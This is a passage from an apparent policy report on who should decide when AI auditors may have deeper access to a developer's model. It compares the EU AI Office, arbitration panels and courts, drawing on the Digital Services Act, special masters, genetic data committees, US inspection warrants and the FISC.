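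The AI Office could also support evaluators that it did not appoint. These evaluators still couldn't order access, but their contracts could let them refer a refused request to the office, along with the finding that prompted it. The office would then decide within a few days whether to demand the access itself, so the developer's refusal would no longer be final.

The Act offers evaluators no such route today. Only the scientific panel can issue an alert, and only companies that build on a developer's model have a formal right to complain. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, which may help it learn what to ask for, but an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement may hesitate to use it.

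An evaluator who hopes to be hired again may also never refer a refusal. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office is developing a system to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and it discussed the system with 19 organizations in July.

The 2026 rules already go further than the AEF-1 checklist for experts whom the Commission appoints itself. The Commission must consider an expert's contracts with the developer or any other AI developer over at least the previous 12 months, so ties to a rival also count. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert in response only if the developer "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the objection. This makes it hard for a developer to stall an evaluation by objecting to the experts conducting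 it.

### What one institution gains and risks

The EU's arrangement saves time because the Commission doesn't have to persuade an outside body that access is justified, but how much time depends on the route. Suppose consulting the Board takes five working days and the developer gets five more to provide access. If the AI Office acts on its own initiative and treats the case as urgent, white-box work can begin after 10 working days. If it waits for an alert, takes two weeks to consider it and then holds a 10-day hearing, the work begins after 30. Only the first route would fit within a 20-day audit.

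Developers have less financial influence over the Commission than over an auditor they pay, so their influence comes more from shaping what the Commission knows. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office has to enforce rules whose key terms developers still partly define, including what counts as "safe" and when they have tested enough. Even with full white-box access, the office might check a model against the developer's own standard. She proposes publicly classifying these choices so that outsiders can see where a developer made a judgement. The Commission could start by using its information requests to ask what result would have made the developer keep testing.

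One objection is that the people who suspect a developer also decide whether their suspicion justifies access. Court review addresses much of this objection. Because the Commission must give reasons, a judge can check whether it had grounds, asked for more than it needed, or used its powers for an improper purpose. But the review usually comes after access has begun, too late to undo a leak. In some EU competition inspections, by contrast, a judge must approve the search beforehand.

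Court review protects much less against trade pressure. The leading developers are mostly American, and the Commission also handles the EU's trade relations with the United States. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A Commission worried about tariffs could decide not to request a model's weights.

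Nobody would be well placed to challenge that decision. The developer would have no reason to sue. Somebody else could accuse the Commission of failing to act, but it would be hard to prove that the Commission had a duty to evaluate the model, because the Act only says that it "may" do so. The Court's power to increase fines doesn't help much either, because a developer that received a lenient fine is unlikely to appeal.

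Trade tensions could also push the Commission the other way, towards demanding an American company's secrets as leverage in trade talks. Court review helps in this case, because the developer has a strong reason to sue and a judge can annul a decision made for an improper purpose. The courts therefore protect developers from political pressure better than they protect the public.

So far there is no public evidence that trade pressure has changed a decision under the AI Act. The Commission sent its first information requests about a month after Trump's threat, and the recipients reportedly included leading developers. But demanding an American company's weights would be much more provocative, and the Commission does not seem to have done that yet.

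A modest reform would require the AI Office to explain in writing, within the existing two weeks, why it closed an alert. A bolder one would reverse the default, so that an alert backed by a majority of the scientific panel led to an evaluation unless the Commission published reasons for stopping it. The Commission could still give in to a trade threat, but it would have to publicly overrule at least 31 experts who had backed the alert.

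## An independent arbiter or expert panel decides

Under the AI Act, the European Commission both suspects a developer and decides whether its suspicion justifies access. An independent arbiter separates these roles. The auditor files a request, the developer answers it, and a neutral person or panel grants, narrows or refuses the access by a fixed deadline. The closest example in AI today is at OpenAI, where Transluce can take a refused request to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, but the committee may not have the power to order access. Evidence on how an arbiter might perform therefore has to come from outside AI, from cases involving social media data, lawsuits over software, and genetic databases.

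Some panels make decisions that a contract or statute obliges the developer to follow. Others only advise whoever holds the power to decide, as the EU's scientific panel does when it sends an alert to the Commission. An advisory panel is easier to set up, but if it advises the developer, the developer can ignore its expert opinion and risk only embarrassment. A rule can also let one official decide with advice from specialists, as the EU does for platform data.

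### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, lets researchers obtain data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that researchers who want non-public data must apply through national regulators. The Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For most large platforms, that coordinator is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

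The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) sets out how applicants are vetted. They must belong to a research organization, have no commercial interest in the project, disclose their funding, and promise to publish their results free of charge. They must also explain why they need the data and how they will protect it. The coordinator applies the necessity and proportionality tests described earlier without requiring grounds to suspect the platform of wrongdoing.

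The same regulation sets most of the time limits below. The two 15-day limits come from the DSA itself.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data, or tells the researcher why it won't | 80 working days, longer if the coordinator gives reasons |
| The platform may ask for changes | 15 days |
| The coordinator rules on the changes | 15 days |
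| The platform may ask for mediation | 5 working days |
| The coordinator and platform agree on a mediator and start | 20 working days |
| Mediation | At most 40 working days |

A platform can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. Commercial considerations may affect how it provides the data, but they do not automatically justify a refusal. An AI rule could similarly let a developer that fears for its trade secrets provide access through a monitored interface, but not let it block access altogether.

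The platform can't delay the decision on its request for changes by withholding information, because the coordinator must decide by the deadline with whatever information it has. Mediation gives the platform limited leverage, since the platform pays for it, the coordinator can decline to take part or end it early, and the coordinator's decision stands if the talks fail.

If everyone uses all the time allowed, the process takes about 166 working days, more than eight times the length of a 20-day audit. So far it has been slower. The system took full effect in October 2025, and by 19 May 2026 coordinators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A day later, a Commission official said no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research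 requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). On 16 September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026) summarized a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who said coordinators had still not approved any applications.

Even an application filed on 19 May would have reached its 80-working-day limit by about 10 September. By the time of Weller's talk, the coordinators had therefore refused, returned or extended all 49 applications, or had missed their own deadline. Weller said coordinators went through several rounds of exchanges with researchers before considering an approval. These are early results, but the delay came from the arbiter's own vetting, before any platform could object. An arbiter for AI audits could avoid much of this delay by vetting auditors before the audit starts and then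 ruling only on what they may access.

Leaving the decision to the platform has also worked badly. Platforms handle requests for public data themselves, and *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X accepted only 4.7 percent of those it received. The Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. According to *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, the Commission's decision treated a processing time of more than two months as undue delay. The coordinators' standard limit is almost twice as long.

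Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, writes that X sent applicants what looked like pre-written questions, each demanding more information, and that these exchanges sometimes went on indefinitely. An arbiter could prevent this by allowing each side one round of questions.

Platforms must also publish a catalogue of the data they hold, though researchers may request data that is not listed. Weller called the catalogues superficial so far, but the idea would suit AI audits, where evaluators often depend on employees to learn what to request. A developer could list its checkpoints, internal tests and logs without revealing their contents.

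A platform can also delay a regulator by suing it. In December 2025, an Irish judge suspended a separate Coimisiún na Meán investigation of X while Elon Musk and X's parent company challenged it. The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026) reports that the court rejected the challenge the following November, eleven months after the suspension. If courts readily suspended an arbiter's rulings, a 48-hour deadline would do little to prevent delays. A contract could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to comply with a ruling before challenging it in court.

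Article 40 may soon apply to OpenAI. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties, according to *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026). Researchers should then be able to apply to the Irish coordinator for data about ChatGPT. The regulation's examples of such data include content recommendations, tests of new features and moderation records, but not weights or activations, so applicants will probably get grey-box access at most.

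### Special masters and source-code inspections

American courts face a similar conflict when one side in a lawsuit needs to read the other's secret code. A federal judge can appoint a special master, often a retired judge or an experienced lawyer, to rule on disputes over evidence. The master must meet the same conflict-of-interest standards as a judge unless the parties and the court agree otherwise. The parties normally have 21 days to object to the master's ruling, and the judge divides the cost of the master between them.

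A special master can rule only on material that someone raises. In Waymo v. Uber, a 2017 case about self-driving cars, special master John Cooper handled disputes over evidence. Shortly before the trial, federal prosecutors told the judge about a letter from a former Uber employee's lawyer, which Uber had not handed over. Cooper concluded that Uber should have handed it over, but he might never have considered the question if the prosecutors had not mentioned the letter.

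The practical terms of an inspection usually go into a protocol. In September 2024, OpenAI agreed on one with authors who were suing it over the use of their books. The authors' representatives could inspect training data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and a visitors' log, and leave phones and cameras outside. They could take notes but not copy the data into them.

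An auditor who wants to run a probe needs more than a reading room. The DSA rules are more useful because they require enough computing power for the research and stop platforms from restricting standard analytical tools unless the coordinator's request allows it. A protocol should also specify who backs up the auditor's work. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased search results that experts for the New York Times had stored on a machine OpenAI provided for a similar inspection. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original file names and folders, and blamed a change the newspaper had requested.

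Once a protocol is in place, reviewers can work under it for weeks without returning to the judge. An arbiter in an AI audit could likewise approve a standard protocol before it begins, so that any later dispute is only about what the auditor may open.

### Data access committees for genetic data

Genetic databases show that a committee can decide quickly. In 2007, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up a data access committee to rule on requests for data from six large genetic studies. In *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* (2013), Ramos and colleagues report that the committee had approved 749 of 945 requests, or 79 percent, by the end of 2011. The median time from receipt to approval fell from 14 days in 2007 to 8 days in 2011. The committee refused at most 21 percent of requests, and perhaps fewer, since some applicants may have withdrawn. Users broke the conditions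 of access in eight known incidents, none of which breached study participants' confidentiality.

The committee had an easier job than an arbiter for AI audits would have. It mainly checked whether a proposed use matched what the participants had consented to, and nobody argued the other side. A developer would contest many requests, and a leak of weights could do more damage than most of those eight incidents. The committee's record is a better guide to routine requests, such as those for another layer or more transcripts under a protocol already in use.

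### A duty arbiter or a panel of three

In the earlier worked example, the auditor asks for deeper access on day 8 of a 20-day audit, and the developer decides on release on day 21. Suppose a single arbiter is on call. The developer has 24 hours to answer, the arbiter questions both sides in one call, and the ruling comes within 48 hours. The auditor can start on day 10.

Now suppose the two sides choose a panel of three after the dispute begins. A fairly brisk timetable might look like this:

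| Task | Working days |
|---|---|
| Each side names one member | 3 |
| The two members choose a chair | 3 |
| Conflict and confidentiality checks | 2 |
| Written arguments and a hearing | 5 |
| Drafting the decision | 2 |

The panel rules on day 23, after the audit has ended and the developer has decided on release. Real panels can take far longer to form. Parties to international disputes often use the UNCITRAL arbitration rules, which allow 30 days for the second side to name its member and another 30 for the two members to agree on a chair. A developer can therefore delay the ruling by using all the time it has.

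Forming the panel takes up more than half the delay. If the same three people had been in place before the audit, they would have needed only the last seven days and could have ruled on day 15.

Nobody has shown that an arbiter can rule on white-box access in 48 hours. In commercial arbitration, the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce comes fairly close. It tries to appoint an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours, and the arbitrator then has five days to decide. A duty arbiter would already know the protocol and would receive a standard request with transcripts attached, but 48 hours would still be demanding. That deadline is more realistic for a request to read two layers through an existing interface than for one to copy the weights.

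A panel of three should make fewer mistakes than a single arbiter. If each member is right 80 percent of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. But the gain shrinks if the members share the same training and former employers, since they will tend to make the same mistakes. It can disappear if each side appoints a member who reliably votes its way, because the chair then decides alone, and the parties have waited three weeks for a decision that a single arbiter could have made.

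### Who sits and who pays

A standing roster is the only practical basis for a 48-hour ruling. It also lets arbiters get security clearance before a dispute arises, which is necessary because clearance can take months and an audit of a model's ability to help build weapons may rely on classified evidence. But a government that issues the clearances can keep someone off the roster by withholding one. Reserving some places for people without clearance, who would hear the unclassified cases, would limit this power.

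Conflict-of-interest rules are harder to write. Experts who advise a coordinator under the DSA must declare that they have no financial or personal ties to the platform or the researchers. AI auditing is a small field, so a strict version of that requirement might leave few qualified arbiters.

It may be better to separate judgement from technical knowledge. A retired judge with no ties to the industry could decide, and specialists who had disclosed their ties could explain the evidence in front of both sides. The judge would have to decide whether the auditor had shown that it needed to train a probe, but wouldn't need to know how to train one. But a judge who can't follow the technical dispute may adopt a specialist's opinion, and then the specialist's ties would matter as much as before.

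Arbiters should receive a fixed fee, whatever they decide, from a pool to which all developers contribute. The Gujarat experiment supports central payment, although it tested auditors rather than arbiters and combined central payment with other reforms. Making the loser pay would discourage small evaluators from filing, even though it would look fair. The DSA makes the platform pay for mediation, which is less of a problem because the mediator can't impose a binding decision.

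A panel of three can still tie if one member falls ill or steps aside over a conflict of interest. The usual solution is to give the chair a casting vote, which makes the choice of chair even more important. A rule could instead specify in advance that after a tie, the auditor gets access through a monitored interface but no copy of the weights.

Written reasons matter most when the arbiter narrows a request, because a compromise can look reasonable and still ruin the audit. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two algorithms, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The auditor only had to measure whether each algorithm treated groups of people differently, yet common ways of reducing and anonymizing records sharply increased the auditor's errors. The study didn't cover language models, but an arbiter who compresses activations or removes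 details from logs runs the same kind of risk. Before a narrowed order takes effect, the auditor should have to state in writing whether the remaining access can still test the claim, because if it can't, the order exposes the developer to risk with no benefit to the audit.

When the DSA coordinator declines to issue a request, it must explain why to the researcher. It publishes a summary of each request it does issue, including the terms of access. An arbiter for AI audits could do the same and keep a fuller version for reviewers. Over time, auditors would learn from these decisions what they need to prove, developers would learn which objections fail, and the two sides might settle more disputes themselves.

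### The appeal board for comprehension audits

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose an appeal board for a different kind of audit. Because AI is writing more of the code at leading developers, they want auditors to question the staff responsible for a piece of research to find out whether anyone at the developer understands it. The staff must answer without AI help. If the staff fail, the developer must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until they understand it.

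The staff or their managers can appeal the auditors' findings to an audit review board. The board doesn't decide on access, but several of its rules would suit an access arbiter.

Restrictions stay in force during an appeal, so a developer has no reason to appeal just to delay them. The equivalent for AI access would be letting the auditor keep working while the developer appeals. This makes sense if the auditor reads activations through a monitored interface, because the board can cut off the connection if the developer wins, but not if the auditor has a copy of the weights.

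The developer also has to hold back the work if the staff don't meet the auditors in time, as if they had failed, until they do meet. An access rule could similarly bar a developer that misses the deadline for opening its interface from releasing the model until it complies. This might work better than a fine on a rich company, though it would need a contract or statute behind it.

The board would normally base its decision on the record of the original meeting, because a new meeting would give the staff time to prepare. An access board could likewise refuse to hear objections that the developer could have raised the first time.

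Bodkin and colleagues would also have the board check whether auditors conduct as many audits as they are allowed to and whether they neglect parts of the company. An access arbiter needs a similar duty, because an arbiter who only answers requests will never notice if an auditor stops asking for access in order to stay on good terms with a developer.

The weak point is that the board could be the developer's own oversight team, which would hardly be neutral. It could also be a regulator if the law requires the audits, or otherwise a body that accredits outside auditors. Bodkin and colleagues consider mandatory audits, in which the developer doesn't choose the auditor, a strong safeguard against conflicts of interest. The same reasoning applies to choosing the board. Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits, and the proposed pilot would not bind the developer to any restriction.

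### Does a panel only move capture to the appointment stage?

A developer may not need to influence an arbiter's rulings if it can influence who becomes an arbiter. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2018), a study of about 9,000 American disputes between investors and financial firms, provides good evidence for this worry. Both sides received the same randomly generated list of arbitrators and could state their preferences. Arbitrators with a record of favouring the industry were still 40 percent more likely to be selected than those who favoured consumers, because the firms knew the records better. AI developers would have the same advantage over a small evaluator that seldom goes to arbitration.

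The study suggests limiting both sides' influence over the choice of arbiter. If the roster's administrator draws the arbiter at random and allows objections only for a stated conflict of interest, a developer gains much less from knowing which arbiters are friendly. Publishing each arbiter's record then mainly helps the people who check for bias.

Neither a random draw nor a larger panel protects against a biased roster. For a roster of twelve members, the table shows the chance that a developer gets a friendly decision-maker.

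| Friendly members on the roster | One arbiter drawn | Majority of three drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33 percent | 24 percent |
| 8 of 12 | 67 percent | 76 percent |

A panel of three helps while friendly members are a minority, but makes things worse once they are a majority. The sceptic is therefore right that appointments matter more than the size of the panel. A captured roster would also be worse than a captured auditor, because it would affect every audit.

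But capturing a roster of arbiters is harder than pressuring one auditor. The developer would have to influence several appointments, perhaps years before it knew which requests it would face, and other people could see and oppose the nominations. Dividing the nominations among developers, evaluators and a public body would make capture even harder, as would limiting arbiters to one term, so that they have no reappointment to protect. However, the leading developers are few and will face many requests, so they have good reason to try.

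Governments can also paralyse an arbiter by leaving its seats empty. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case. The United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, only one member remained, and the body could no longer take new appeals. An AI audit roster could guard against this by keeping members in office until their successors arrive and letting a second body fill any seat left empty for more than, say, 60 days.

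## A court or court-like body decides

A rule could give the decision to a judge instead of an arbiter. Judges usually have secure tenure, the developer doesn't pay them, and they can punish a company that disobeys. A judge can step in before the auditor gets access, when the developer refuses access, or afterwards.

| Model | Who goes to court | When access begins | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
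| Warrant before access | The agency or auditor that wants access | After a judge approves | The judge may hear only one side |
| Demand that a court enforces | The developer, to object, or the agency, if the developer ignores the demand | At once if the developer agrees, otherwise after a ruling | The developer gains time by refusing |
| Review after access | The developer | Before any ruling | A judge cannot undo a leak |

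Courts have developed these models for homes, workplaces and private communications. How they would treat model weights is an inference.

### Warrants for inspections in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches by the government. It would apply if a federal agency compelled access or sent an auditor to get it, but it doesn't restrict a private auditor working under a contract.

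In November 1963, San Francisco housing inspectors asked three times to inspect a man's home. He refused because they had no warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that he had the right to insist on a warrant. The city had argued that a judge could only rubber-stamp a decision to inspect a whole area. The Court replied that without a warrant, the occupant couldn't tell whether the law required the inspection, how far the inspector could go, or whether the inspector had any authority.

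The Court also made these warrants easy to get. The city needed only reasonable standards for choosing which buildings to inspect, such as the time since the last visit, and not evidence about that particular home. The Court called this "probable cause", although it is a much weaker test than the one for a criminal search. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), decided the same day, the Court extended the warrant requirement to businesses.

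If the same reasoning applied to AI, an agency with a suitable statute could get a warrant for a yearly white-box inspection of every model above a certain size, without suspecting any developer. To escalate partway through an audit, the agency would need either specific evidence or a plan stating in advance which test results lead to a deeper inspection.

In 1975, an inspector from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) visited a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant and turned the inspector away. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with him, although the statute expressly allowed such visits. The Court said that without a warrant, inspectors in the field had almost unlimited discretion over whom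 to search and when. OSHA objected that firms would hide hazards while it went to court. The Court answered that a judge could issue a warrant *ex parte*, meaning without telling the firm.

A law that let agency staff demand weights on the spot would therefore probably fail, unless frontier AI fell under the exception discussed below. The ruling also affects how to word a request. The Court said that defining a search's scope is particularly important when the search covers documents, and it rejected OSHA's claim that inspectors could review a broad range of records without a warrant. A warrant for "the model and all related records" would invite a challenge that an itemized one might avoid.

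Agencies can't use these easier warrants for every purpose. Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use* describes a May 2025 case in which a federal court refused one for a workplace immigration raid because the government had not met the criminal standard. An agency that wanted a model's weights to prosecute the developer would probably have to meet that standard too.

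### Agency demands that a court enforces

Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Supreme Court struck the rule down 5–4 in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty.

The Court described a simple alternative in which an officer can issue an administrative subpoena, a written demand that needs neither a judge nor probable cause. An owner who objects can ask a neutral decision-maker to cancel it. If the officer reasonably suspects that the owner will tamper with the register, the officer can guard it until the hearing. The Court expected few owners to object.

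An AI agency could similarly order the developer to preserve the checkpoint and its logs immediately, and to give white-box access to the model by a set date. A judge would have to rule only if the developer objected, and the evidence would be safe in the meantime. The decision-maker need not be a judge in an ordinary court, because the Supreme Court gave an administrative law judge, who works within an agency, as an example of an acceptable decision-maker. An arbiter appointed under a statute might also qualify.

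If a company ignores a subpoena, the agency normally has to ask a court to enforce it. The agency only has to show that its demand falls within its legal powers, is specific enough, and seeks relevant information. But overcoming even a weak defence takes time. In September 2023, Elon Musk failed to appear after the Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed him to testify about his purchases of Twitter shares. The commission went to court the next month, but he did not testify until October 2024.

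Subpoenas traditionally cover documents and testimony, but an auditor seeking white-box access may also need the developer's engineers to build an interface. In February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case in March after finding another way to unlock the phone, so no appeals court settled whether a judge could demand such work. An agency that wanted to examine a closed model would have no such alternative, so a statute should explicitly require the developer to build the interface.

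### Could frontier AI count as a closely regulated industry?

American law makes an exception to the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" industries. In 1982, police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law that allowed warrantless inspections, and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search in *New York v. Burger* (1987), reasoning that owners of closely regulated businesses expect less privacy, but it set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to serve that interest. The law must also substitute for a warrant by making clear to owners that they are subject to inspection and by limiting the time, place and scope of inspections.

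By 2015, the Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. In *Opinion analysis*, Little read the hotel ruling as restricting the exception.

The novelty of frontier AI would not rule out warrantless inspections. In the junkyard case, the Court repeated an earlier warning that it would be absurd to exempt new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power just because they are new. In the hotel case, the Court said that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". The government could argue that a model able to break into computer systems poses such a risk.

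Developers don't yet face the kind of regulation that would lead them to expect inspections. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary framework for giving the federal government access to certain models before release. The law firm doubts that the framework is really voluntary, because the government can threaten export controls. But such pressure falls short of a law that specifies when inspectors will come and what they may open. California's SB 53 requires incident reports, which are also very different from regular inspections.

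Congress could strengthen the government's case by licensing frontier developers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses licensing schemes modelled on those for aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, and concludes that constitutional protection for free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. Licences that required regular inspections would make it much easier to argue that the industry is closely regulated. A power to inspect probably wouldn't be enough on its own, because in the hotel case the Court remarked that Los Angeles was wise not to argue that its inspection rule itself made hotels closely regulated.

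The boundaries of the exception are still in dispute. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a Kansas law that required a kennel owner to open his premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival, and told the lower court to determine whether the business was closely regulated. According to a summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the factors include the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the regulation is, whether other jurisdictions have similar rules, and the threat the industry could pose. Only the last would support treating frontier AI as closely regulated. A state that wanted to inspect developers might also face an obstacle in its own constitution. New York would, because its highest court rejected the exception in *People v. Scott* (1992).

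In *Thompson v. Wilson*, Milito, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to Maine's requirement that lobster boats carry GPS trackers. A ruling could matter for AI, since giving a government evaluator a permanent feed from a training run would be more like putting a tracker on a boat than sending an officer to visit a junkyard.

Even if frontier AI qualified as a closely regulated industry, the exception would be a poor fit for escalation. It suits regular inspections, whereas an escalation follows from suspicion about one model. Los Angeles would have lost even if hotels had been closely regulated, partly because its rule let police choose which hotels to search. The government would also struggle to show that skipping the warrant was necessary if an order to preserve the checkpoint already protected the evidence. A demand followed by quick review is therefore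 a safer basis for an American rule.

### What a national judge may check in the EU

Under Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission can decide on its own to inspect the business premises of a company it suspects of breaking competition law, and the company must let it in. If the company resists and the Commission needs help from the police, national law may require a judge's approval, which the Commission can also seek in advance. The Commission always needs a national judge's approval to search a private home, such as a director's.

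When a company resists an inspection of its premises, a national judge checks that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the planned use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge can ask the Commission to explain why it suspects the company and how serious the suspected violation is, but cannot demand the Commission's file or question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU courts can decide whether the inspection decision was lawful, which keeps national judges from reaching different answers about the same case.

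Evaluations under the AI Act don't require anyone to enter a building, and the Act doesn't involve a national judge in them. Lawmakers could add one, but a judge with these limited powers couldn't consider whether the auditor needs white-box access at all. That is the main dispute in an escalation, so the judge would offer developers little protection.

The EU courts can examine an inspection decision much more thoroughly, but usually after the inspection. In the Deutsche Bahn case of 2015, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission did not need a judge's prior approval, because a court could fully review its decision later. The Court still annulled two of the three inspection decisions. Before the first inspection, the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate suspicion, and they then found documents about it. An AI auditor could create the same problem by briefing its analysts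 on suspicions that the access order doesn't cover.

Court review can take years. The European Commission inspected the offices of several French supermarket groups in February 2017. In March 2023, the Court of Justice annulled the inspection decisions because the Commission had not properly recorded the interviews behind its suspicions.

### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) in 1978 to rule on government requests to wiretap or search suspected spies and terrorists. The Chief Justice selects its 11 judges from the federal courts for single terms of up to seven years. The judges normally hear only the government's side, and most targets never learn that the court considered their case.

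A judge in a one-sided hearing depends on the applicant's honesty. In 2016 and 2017, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in them, and some of the omitted information weakened the case against Page. An auditor could similarly mislead a judge, even by accident, by leaving out an innocent explanation for a test result. If the developer were at the hearing, it would point out that explanation.

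The court changes or refuses more requests than its approval rate for final applications suggests. The Department of Justice (2026) reports that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, eight of them with modifications. But the government must normally submit a draft at least seven days before it wants the court to consider a request, and the courts' administrative office counts these drafts separately. Of 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches, the court granted 157, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so by this count it changed or refused 39 percent.

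Critics see the high approval rate as deference. The judges hear from only one party, on matters of national security, and no one present will appeal an approval that goes too far. Even among the drafts, the court refused only about 1 percent outright, and a "modified" order may differ from the draft by only a few words.

The other explanation is that the government fixes or drops weak applications before filing the final version. The figures for drafts support this, since they include applications the government withdrew after learning the court would not grant them as submitted. In 2013, the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, reported that over three months about 24 percent of matters had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions.

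The evidence for filtering shows that the judges don't sign everything they receive, but it doesn't show that they approve the right requests. In the Page case, the filtering missed what the applicant had left out. A court for AI audits should publish the outcomes of both drafts and final requests, with a short description of what changed.

The court or court-like body should also control its own statistics. The U.S. Code's *Annual reports* provision subjects the FISC's figures to a declassification review. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, the 2024 report first appeared with the number of one type of request blacked out. The office restored the number in June 2025, after the executive branch stopped treating it as classified. The executive branch files these requests, so it could hide how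 many it had made.

In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize surveillance before the court approves it. The Attorney General must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally can't use what it learned unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

The head of an AI agency could have a similar power when a developer is about to release a suspect model. The auditor would start at once, and a judge would confirm or end the access within a week. But the ban on using what was learned would protect the developer less than it protects a wiretap target, because the auditor can't forget a trade secret and the most important findings would probably fall under the exception for threats to life. Emergency access should therefore be limited to a monitored interface.

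Congress changed the one-sided hearings in 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act. When a request raises a new or significant legal question, the court must appoint an outside advocate, called an *amicus curiae*, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. The advocate can make arguments about privacy or explain the technology, but doesn't represent the target. The Administrative Office must publish the name of each advocate appointed and how many times the court found an appointment inappropriate.

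An advocate in an AI court would be more useful to people who aren't present than to the developer, which could speak for itself. Users whose conversations are in the training records might want a narrower search than either side proposes. The public might want a broader one if the auditor has asked for too little.

### Adapting a court to AI audits

In most escalations, the judge could hear both sides, because the developer already knows about the audit. The judge could close the hearing to keep trade secrets from the public and rivals, and later publish the reasons for the decision with the secrets removed. A one-sided hearing makes sense mainly for the first order to preserve evidence, when a warning could lead a developer to delete it.

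A judge could rely on an adviser or a special master for technical questions. Europe's Unified Patent Court goes further by letting engineers and scientists sit as judges alongside lawyers. It can also order an inspection without first hearing the company, restrict who sees the results, and review the order afterwards if the company asks within 30 days. These features make it a closer model for AI than a court that deals with hotel registers.

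But patent judges hear many cases, while a court for AI audits might hear only a handful a year, too few for its judges to build up experience. It would be more practical to train a small group of existing judges and have them take turns on duty. FISC judges already work this way, travelling to Washington in rotation and hearing ordinary cases the rest of the time.

The next table applies several real procedures to the earlier worked example, in which the auditor asks for deeper access on day 8 of a 20-day audit. The days are working days.

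| Procedure | Where it comes from | When access could start |
|---|---|---|
| Access first, ruling within a week | Emergency surveillance | Day 8 |
| Duty judge reached by telephone | Police warrants in many US states | Day 8 or 9 |
| Draft filed a week ahead | FISC | Day 13 |
| Ordinary court application after a refusal | OSHA's first order against Barlow | About day 85 |

Telephone warrants are fast partly because the judge hears only from the police. A developer would need time to respond to the request, so if it is contested, access on day 10 is more realistic, as it is with a duty arbiter.

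Secret courts also slow down when a company contests a demand. In November 2007, the US government asked the FISC to make Yahoo comply with surveillance demands. The court took until April 2008 to rule in the government's favour. It then refused to suspend its order while Yahoo appealed, and the government sought a fine of $250,000 for each day Yahoo refused to comply. Yahoo began to comply in May and lost its appeal in August. If the court had suspended the order, Yahoo would have delayed compliance by another three months.

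A developer would have a good argument for suspending the order during an appeal. American judges consider whether the company is likely to win its appeal and whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. A leaked trade secret is a standard example. The argument is much weaker if the auditor works through a monitored interface.

### Secure tenure, limited reach

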